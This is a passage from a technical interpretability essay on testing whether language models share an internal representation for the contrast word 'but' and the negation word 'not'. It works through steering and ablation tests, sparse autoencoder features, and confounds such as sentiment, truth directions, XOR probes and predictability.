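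After each removal, the experimenter should test both abilities, using the waiters prompts and the two separate tasks. Removing d(but) should weaken contrast. If it doesn't, d(but) was a poor direction and the other results mean little.

Both kinds of intervention need comparison directions. Random directions are again too weak a comparison. In the study by Ong and colleagues, random directions changed the behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, but between 33% and 50% of pairs of real behaviours affected each other significantly. Some transfer between "but" and "not" would therefore be unsurprising even without a special connection. Testing the directions for "because" and "very" shows how much transfer to expect. Raj also used directions computed after shuffling the examples' labels, which keeps the same activations but breaks their connection with the behaviour. The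 model should also answer some unrelated questions under each intervention, because a change that damages everything would also damage contrast and negation.

### What each pattern of results would mean

In this table, a high cosine means one that is well above the null and close to the ceiling for "but" and "yet".

| Cosine | Adding the other word's direction | Removing the other word's direction | Most likely explanation |
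|---|---|---|---|
| High | has the native effect | weakens the ability | a shared representation |
| High | has no effect | has no effect | a common marker that neither ability depends on |
| High | has the native effect | has no effect | a direction that can cause the effect, with another route in ordinary runs |
| Low | has the native effect | has little effect | separate directions that lead to the same later step |
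| Low | has no effect | has no effect | separate mechanisms, at least at this layer and position |
| Either | has no effect | weakens unrelated abilities too | general damage |

The second row corresponds to the toy model with three numbers, where a probe could detect both words from a number that did not affect the answer. The result in the fourth row would be a reason to repeat the test in later layers, where the two routes may have merged. But if they merge only in the last few layers, the step they share may be just the choice of "bad".

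The fifth row would be weaker evidence than it looks, because a failure to transfer might reflect sentence structure instead of a difference between contrast and negation. Boguraev and colleagues found that their directions transferred between constructions, but apparently not between one-clause and two-clause sentences. "Not" applies within a clause, while "but" links two. Testing "not" in the second clause as well as the first would help separate these explanations.

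Transfer may also work only one way. For example, adding d(not) might reverse the judgment of the food, while adding d(but) never makes a translation negative. The simplest explanation is that d(but) doesn't capture contrast well, and testing it on the contrast prompts should show whether this is true.

Another possibility is that d(not) and d(but) overlap only partly. Suppose that reversing a judgment requires a component c, while negating a sentence requires both c and a second component n. Suppose also that "not" produces both, while "but" produces c and a component specific to "but". Adding d(not) to a contrast prompt would then supply c, which is all that contrast requires, but adding d(but) to a negation prompt would not supply n. Transfer would work in only one direction even though the two words share c. Removing d(but) should still weaken negation, because it removes part of c.

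A third explanation is that contrast and negation share no internal structure, and negation affects the expected judgment of the food only as a side effect, much as steering towards thoroughness affected how often a model admitted uncertainty. In that case, removing d(but) would leave negation intact.

One-way transfer is common even where there is good evidence for sharing. Boguraev and colleagues found that some constructions were better sources of transferable directions and others were better recipients. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) summarises the pattern as transfer from frequent constructions, such as questions, to rare ones. Frequency is less likely to explain one-way transfer between "but" and "not", because both words are very common. It could matter for "although" or "nonetheless".

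### Public features for "but" and "not"

Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up sparse autoencoder features, includes one that seems at first to represent both contrast and negation. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled this feature, number 6065 at layer 12 of Gemma-2B-IT (a small Google model), as "conjunctions indicating contrast, specifically 'but' and 'not'".

The rest of the entry gives little support to the second half of that label. The ten tokens that the feature promotes most include "nonetheless" and several fragments of computer code, but no negation word. The feature is active on 0.171% of tokens. "But" and "not" each make up very roughly 0.4% of the words in ordinary English, so the feature must be inactive for most occurrences of at least one of them. It could be a feature for "but" that also happens to be active in phrases like "but not". The entry has no example texts that would settle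 this.

Automatic labels are unreliable in general. *DECODE* (2026) notes that the language models that write them tend to give explanations that don't match what the feature does. A label can also fit the passages it came from and fail elsewhere. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test, although the features were never active in new text written to match the labels. For three of them, this may be because the new text began with the relevant words.

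Looking at the strongest examples doesn't solve the problem. Stanford NLP has a page of excerpts for a concept labelled as words that indicate "contrast or exception". Only two of the nine top excerpts contain such a word ("while" and "despite"). The others include code for the Fibonacci sequence and a question about the charging port on a Tesla. More of the lower-ranked excerpts contain "however" or "nonetheless", so the label has some basis, but the top examples alone would not have suggested it.

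Even if one sparse autoencoder feature is accurately labeled as representing both "not" and "but", the model itself may represent the two words separately. A sparse autoencoder has a limited set of features, called its dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that too small a dictionary can merge components that often occur together into one feature, which researchers call hedging. Phrases like "not tea but coffee" would encourage the autoencoder to merge the two words in this way.

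GPT-2 Small seems to point the other way, because at layer 7 it has separate features for the two words.

| Feature | Automatic label | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 4581 | instances of the word "but" | "nevertheless", "nonetheless" |
| 2986 | negation or contradiction | "necessarily", "exactly", "entirely" |
| 1211 | negation or contradiction | "advisable", "uncommon", "easy" |

The promoted words make sense as continuations, as in the common phrases "not necessarily", "not exactly", "it is not advisable" and "it is not easy". The features therefore seem to help predict what usually follows each word, which is quite different for "but" and "not". This doesn't explain how the model reverses a judgment several words later.

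GPT-3.5 Turbo also gave the two negation features the same label. Separate features don't necessarily mean separate representations. The autoencoder has more likely divided one concept into several features than found two unrelated kinds of negation in GPT-2 Small, one for "not necessarily" and another for "not advisable".

Such splitting is normal. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. No general punctuation feature remains, but each new vector still contains the general direction, since every comma is a punctuation mark. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that splitting follows from how autoencoders are trained, so it isn't evidence that the model lacks the general concept. The number of features a concept splits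 into also depends on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) concludes that there is no single correct set of features.

Features for "but" and "not" could share a hidden component in the same way. Suppose their vectors are c + b and c + n, where c, b and n have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. The dictionary would list no feature for c, but the cosine between the two features' vectors would be 0.5. The experimenter can check for a shared component by computing this cosine, then removing each vector from the activations on the other word's prompts, as with the mean directions.

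The same label can also cover features with different functions. A Gemma-2-2B feature on Neuronpedia, labelled as marking contrast or exception, promotes "but", "however" and the Spanish word "pero", so it is probably most useful when the model is about to predict a connective. The "but" feature in GPT-2 Small promotes words that come later, so it is probably most useful once the model has read "but". Only the second kind could explain how "but" changes the judgment of the food. The Gemma feature's top ten tokens include "pero" but not "sino", the Spanish "but" for corrections. Corrections are the kind of contrast most closely tied to negation.

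The negation features Nguyen and colleagues identified are better candidates than any of these, because they are known to change what a model writes. Their Llama feature is active mostly on the words around a negation rather than on "not" itself, so it may represent the effect of "not" on a sentence. An experimenter could run the waiters prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and see whether this feature is more active after "but" than after "and". This would take very little computing, and a positive result would be a good reason to run the full test.

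## Other features that could make contrast and negation look alike

Even if the transfer and removal tests show that adding or removing d(not) changes how the model handles "but", the direction might represent something other than opposition. It might represent bad news, doubt about whether a statement is true, or difficulty in predicting the next word, since any of these could accompany both words.

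### Sentiment

If most of the prompts begin with praise and the model has a direction running from bad to good, d(but) and d(not) will both point towards the bad end.

Models seem to have a direction for sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, computed candidate directions from short artificial film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and their negative counterparts. They then swapped the part of the activation along each direction between positive and negative reviews. In Pythia-1.4b, a small research model, a direction optimised for this kind of swap reversed the prediction for all the artificial reviews and for 53.5% of phrases from real ones. A direction from simple clustering reversed 73% and 15% respectively, and random directions reversed less than 1%.

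Removing the sentiment direction from a larger Pythia model lowered its accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy started at 100% because the test included only reviews that the model had already classified correctly, so it could only fall. But removing a random direction lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Negation can reverse a word's sign along the sentiment direction. In GPT-2 Small, "like" in "I don't like you" starts out positive and becomes negative after a few layers. The sign changed in at least 96% of 27 such examples, whichever method Tigges and colleagues used to find the direction.

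They also found that models collect sentiment at punctuation marks. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy on the real reviews to 82%, about half the drop caused by removing it everywhere. The waiters prompts have a comma just before the connective, and that comma can already carry a bad impression after "The waiters are not friendly" or a good one after "The waiters are friendly". "But" comes after the comma, so it can't change what the comma carries. "Not" and "but" could therefore affect sentiment by different routes and still leave the same bad impression at the last token.

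Using equal numbers of frames about friendly and rude waiters reduces this problem but may not remove it. "Not friendly" usually means unfriendly, while "not rude" is only faint praise. If "not" moves sentiment by −3 in the first case and +1 in the second, the average shift is still −1.

A better check compares "but" in the friendly frames with "not" in the rude frames. Suppose each word adds a marker of opposition, m, and also moves sentiment by s, downwards in the friendly frames and upwards in the rude ones. If m and s are at right angles, the cosine between the two shifts is

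(|m|² − |s|²) / (|m|² + |s|²)

This is 1 if the words share only the marker, −1 if they share only sentiment, and 0 if the marker and sentiment parts are equally large. Comparing the words within the friendly frames would give 1 in all three cases.

The experimenter can also remove the sentiment direction and recalculate the cosine. If r is the original cosine between d(but) and d(not), and a and b are their cosines with the sentiment direction, the new value is

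(r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If r = 0.5 and a = b = −0.7, the similarity left after removing sentiment is only 0.02, so sentiment would explain nearly all of the original similarity. Removing sentiment is less useful for judging effects on the completion, because it would disable any mechanism that chooses between "good" and "bad".

Sentences with neutral sentiment avoid this difficulty. One template is "The radio is [not] plugged in, and/but its light is ___", with "on" and "off" as the answers. It follows the same sign rule as the cafe prompts, so "not" or "but" alone makes "off" more likely, and the two together restore "on". A light that is off might still suggest a fault, so the experimenter should measure how far "but" and "not" move activations along the sentiment direction in these prompts. If d(not) computed from the radio prompts works on the "but" prompts about waiters, sentiment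 is an unlikely explanation.

### Truth and polarity

"Not" also changes whether a statement is true, and a model's activations contain information about that as well. Early probes for truth worked on statements like "Paris is in France" but failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They read activations at the full stop that ended each statement and approximated them as

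activation ≈ μ + τt(G) + τp t(P)

where μ is the average for that type of statement, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction, t(G), distinguishes true from false in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t(P), reverses for negated ones.

| Statement | True? | Sign along t(G) | Sign along t(P) |
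|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | no | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | no | − | + |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, because their signs agree on those statements. On negated statements, the t(P) component pushes the probe's output toward the wrong answer.

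Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The measure was the chance that a direction scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect reversal. For the affirmative direction, this chance was 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. For the general direction, it was 0.954 on negated statements.

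The share of truth-related variation that each direction accounts for depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that t(P) accounted for about 38% at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and t(G) for about 10%. At layer 12, the depth that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, t(G) accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-direction picture describes a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of the model.

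They say that the early probes mainly capture polarity, but polarity alone can't explain the scores. Negated statements all have the same polarity, so a probe that captured only polarity would score 0.5 on them, and theirs scored close to 0. In the table, the sign along t(P) is positive for both statements that pair Paris with France, so t(P) may represent whether a statement would be true without any "not". If so, the model would start from the association between Paris and France and apply the negation later. This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that attention brings negation to the last token around layer 14 of Llama-3.1.

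More capable models may also represent truth more consistently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The study counted any score above 0.5 as success. It also tested only one layer per model, so some of the failures may come from reading a layer where t(P) was still strong.

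### Whether "but" moves either truth direction

The datasets of Bürger and colleagues include statements joined by "and" and "or", but none joined by "but". We can still use the table to predict the effect of "not". Negating "Paris is in France" makes the statement false, which lowers its value along t(G), while negating "Paris is in Australia" makes the statement true, which raises its value. Neither change affects the value along t(P). With equal numbers of true and false statements, the changes along t(G) should cancel, and d(not) should contain neither truth direction. If most statements are true before negation, d(not) will point towards falsehood.

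The signs are a simplification, because models may not represent falsehood as the exact opposite of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared separately trained directions for "true" and "false" and found that they were not strict opposites. Even a balanced average could therefore still contain some of the truth signal.

Replacing "and" with "but" should not change a sentence's value along either truth direction. "Paris is in France, but Rome is in Italy" is odd because nothing suggests a contrast, but it is still true. If the value along t(G) falls when "but" replaces "and", the model may be treating oddness as a sign of falsehood. Then d(but) could resemble a d(not) computed from mostly true statements, which negation makes false, without representing opposition. Researchers can test this by balancing true and false statements and checking whether the resemblance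 disappears.

Bürger and colleagues also trained a polarity direction, which distinguishes negated from affirmative statements regardless of truth. A shift towards its negated end after "but" would be more interesting, because the balancing would not remove it, though it would still need the causal tests. The experimenter should also recompute the direction from statements negated with "never" or "un-", in case the original mostly detects the word "not".

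### A meaningless marker in place of "not"

Inserting a word changes a sentence even if the word is meaningless. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested this by replacing "not" with "ttt". It used 625 pairs of harmful and harmless claims, in which one claim negated the other. About half of the harmful claims and half of the harmless claims contained "not", so a probe could not separate the two groups by detecting that word.

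They trained the probe without labels, by adding "Yes" and "No" to each claim and teaching the probe to give the two versions opposite scores. They also calculated a contradiction index, which is high when the probe scores a claim and its opposite as both true or both false. In the larger models, the index differed by an average of 0.32 between the data with real negation and the data with "ttt", compared with 0.07 between two ways of phrasing the contrast. The probe was therefore responding to more than the position of an extra token.

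Some models showed no such difference. The researchers interpret this as a lack of robust internal representations, but those models' accuracy was already near chance when the negation was real, so it couldn't fall much. Among models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, only 1.6% of layers separated harmful from harmless claims with at least 75% accuracy when the negation was real, compared with 28% of layers in the larger models.

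The same replacement would help with "but". The experimenter can compute one direction from "The waiters are friendly, ttt the food is" and another from "The waiters are ttt friendly, and the food is". If these are as similar as d(but) and d(not), the similarity may reflect only an interruption in the sentence. Using several markers is better than using one, because a tokenizer may split "ttt" into more tokens than "but", and Sadiekh and colleagues found that the effect of the choice of marker varied with the model's architecture.

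### Combinations of features

In the cafe prompts, the expected judgment changes when exactly one of "but" and "not" is present. This pattern is called an exclusive-or, or XOR. A probe that adds up separate signals for the two words cannot detect it. Suppose "not" adds n to the probe's score and "but" adds b. If the score is c with neither word, it is c + n with "not", c + b with "but", and c + n + b with both. To detect an XOR, the probe needs the two scores with exactly one word to be above some threshold and the other two to be below it. But both pairs have the same total, 2c + n + b, so no threshold can work.

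Whether an accurate XOR probe is evidence that the model has computed a reversal depends on how many such combinations models represent, which is debated. In one experiment, researchers put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, half of which were negated, and trained probes on Llama-2-13B. A probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for that information. After the researchers shuffled the model's weights, the probe could not exceed 75% accuracy, which a probe can reach just by detecting whether either word is present, so the model's training had evidently produced the combination.

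One explanation is that models compute many combinations in advance because later layers might use some of them. Another is that the combinations are by-products. For example, "Alice" and "not" may compete for the same attention heads, so that the model encodes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present. A probe can detect any such difference if it is consistent.

The by-product explanation seems more likely for arbitrary pairs. The combination accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than either word did. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice" also worked well on those beginning with "Bob", when it should have done badly if the combination had been as strong as either word. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model could also devote little capacity to a combination that is useful. The direction t(P) is also an XOR of two features, being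 true and being negated, but it has an obvious use if it represents the statement without its "not".

For "but" and "not", even a by-product could look like a shared representation. Suppose that each word has its own direction of length 1, and that exactly one of them being present adds a further direction of length k, with all three at right angles. Adding "not" to a plain prompt then adds the direction for "not" and the XOR direction. Adding "but" adds the direction for "but" and the same XOR direction. The cosine between the two changes is

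k² / (1 + k²)

This is 0.5 if k is 1 but only 0.08 if k is 0.3, so a weak XOR direction would have little effect on the cosine. A probe is more easily affected. A probe trained to detect "not" in prompts without "but" may use the XOR direction, which predicts "not" equally well in those prompts. It will then respond to "but" in affirmative prompts, even though the model has no general concept of opposition.

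Two further comparisons help separate the explanations. One measures the shift from "and" to "but" in prompts that already contain "not". The other repeats the analysis with an irrelevant word, such as "Alice", in place of "but".

| What the shared part represents | "But" in an affirmative prompt | "But" in a negated prompt | Does "Alice" overlap with "not" in the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the presence of an opposing word | increases it | increases it or leaves it unchanged | no |
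| exactly one of two words, as a by-product | increases it | decreases it | yes |
| a reversed judgment | increases it | decreases it | no |

The last two rows differ only in the final column, and a by-product could happen to be stronger for "but" than for "Alice". Swapping the shared part between prompts and checking the completion is a more direct test, because a by-product should have little effect on the completion.

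Since "ttt" appeared exactly where "not" had been, an XOR of "ttt" with the rest of the claim would have separated harmful from harmless claims just as well as an XOR with "not". The results with "ttt" were weaker, which suggests that the larger models did not represent that combination prominently. This is not strong evidence against models representing arbitrary combinations, since a probe trained without labels might miss a direction that a supervised probe would find.

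### How the truth of a clause affects the whole sentence

"But" joins two complete statements, and the truth of the sentence depends on both. In *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026) found that a probe can read the truth of each part of a conjunction separately from the truth of the whole. They could also change the truth value of the whole by changing the activations for one part, which suggests that models build the truth value of the whole from those of its parts.

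"But" has the same truth conditions as "and", so changing whether a model treats one clause as true should affect sentences with either word in the same way. If an experimenter makes the model treat "Rome is in Italy" as false, it should also treat "Paris is in France, but Rome is in Italy" as false, but it should treat "Rome is not in Italy" as true. If "but" and "not" share any structure, it is therefore probably outside the model's representation of truth.

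A probe may fail on sentences with "but" because they are compound, not because of anything specific to "but". In Bürger and colleagues' study, a classifier based on t(G) was about 94% accurate on simple statements about new topics but 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or". *ccs on compound sentences* reports that unsupervised truth probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones in Llama 2 70B, with some improvement in Llama 3 70B. Isolating the effect of "but" therefore requires comparing it with "and" in otherwise identical sentences.

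A model could still learn to separate "but" from "and" because people use the two words differently. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) trained models on artificial text in formal languages and found that none clearly distinguished all the symbols with different meanings, such as AND and OR. "And" and "but" are the reverse case, since they have the same logic but are used differently, and models learn from differences in use.

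Composition also raises a problem for the search for a shared direction. Adding a fixed vector moves every activation the same way, but a reversal has to turn good into bad and bad into good. If u is a direction of length 1 that represents the expected judgment, with zero as neutral, the following operation reverses the judgment in both cases:

h′ = h − 2(h · u)u

Reversing the sign of the value along u changes 3 to −3 and −3 to 3. Over a balanced set of frames, these changes average to zero. Because d(but) and d(not) are average changes, they could have nothing in common even if one component reversed the sign for both words.

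*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) offers some precedent for treating negation as an operation of this general kind. It estimated linear transformations for logical words in a recurrent network, an older type of language model. The transformation for negation matched the network's behaviour more closely than those for "and" or "or". An experimenter could learn a transformation from affirmative activations to negated ones, apply it to activations from prompts with "and", and check whether the results resemble activations from prompts with "but". A transformation learned from "very" could be tested the same way for comparison. The frames need to include both friendly and rude waiters, because a fixed shift could look like a reversal if they all started from the same judgment.

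### Low predictability

"But" and "not" can both make the next word harder to predict, as in the cafe and robin sentences. If a model represents its own uncertainty, d(but) and d(not) could both contain that representation.

The usual measure of uncertainty about the next word is entropy, −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the probability of word w. It is 1 bit when two words are equally likely and 3 bits when eight are. An experimenter can calculate entropy for every prompt and choose some frames in which "but" raises it and others in which "but" lowers it. The radio prompts may be of the second kind. "The radio is plugged in, and its light is" could continue with "on", "green" or "blinking", whereas replacing "and" with "but" makes "off" the obvious next word. If d(but) still resembles d(not) in frames where "but" lowers entropy, uncertainty about the next word cannot explain the resemblance.

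"But" and "not" may also look alike because both are unexpected. Where "and" was more likely, a model's response to "but" may partly reflect surprise, and the same applies to "not" where an affirmative sentence was more likely. Surprise is separate from entropy, because an unlikely word can make the next one easy to predict. The "ttt" prompts give a rough idea of the effect of surprise, though "ttt" is far more surprising than either real word. A fairer comparison uses ordinary words that are about as improbable in their positions as "but" and "not".

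The words that mark contrast and negation could also look alike because both introduce something the model has learned is false. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context to a statement changed the difference between the activations for true and false versions, and that the change was larger when the context contradicted the model's stored knowledge. "Rome is not in Italy" contradicts such knowledge, whereas "Rome is not in Spain" is consistent with it. Using only negated statements like the second, and contrasts that the facts support, would rule out this explanation.

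Truth directions may have developed because they help with prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model learned to separate the two because the truth of one statement helped it predict the next. A representation meaning "expect a change from what came before" could develop in a similar way, because it would help a model predict what follows both "but" and "not". Unlike general uncertainty, this representation would favour particular answers, making "off" more likely after one description of the radio and "on" more likely after the other. It is close to the idea of opposition that motivated the comparison, so finding it would be evidence for a shared representation.
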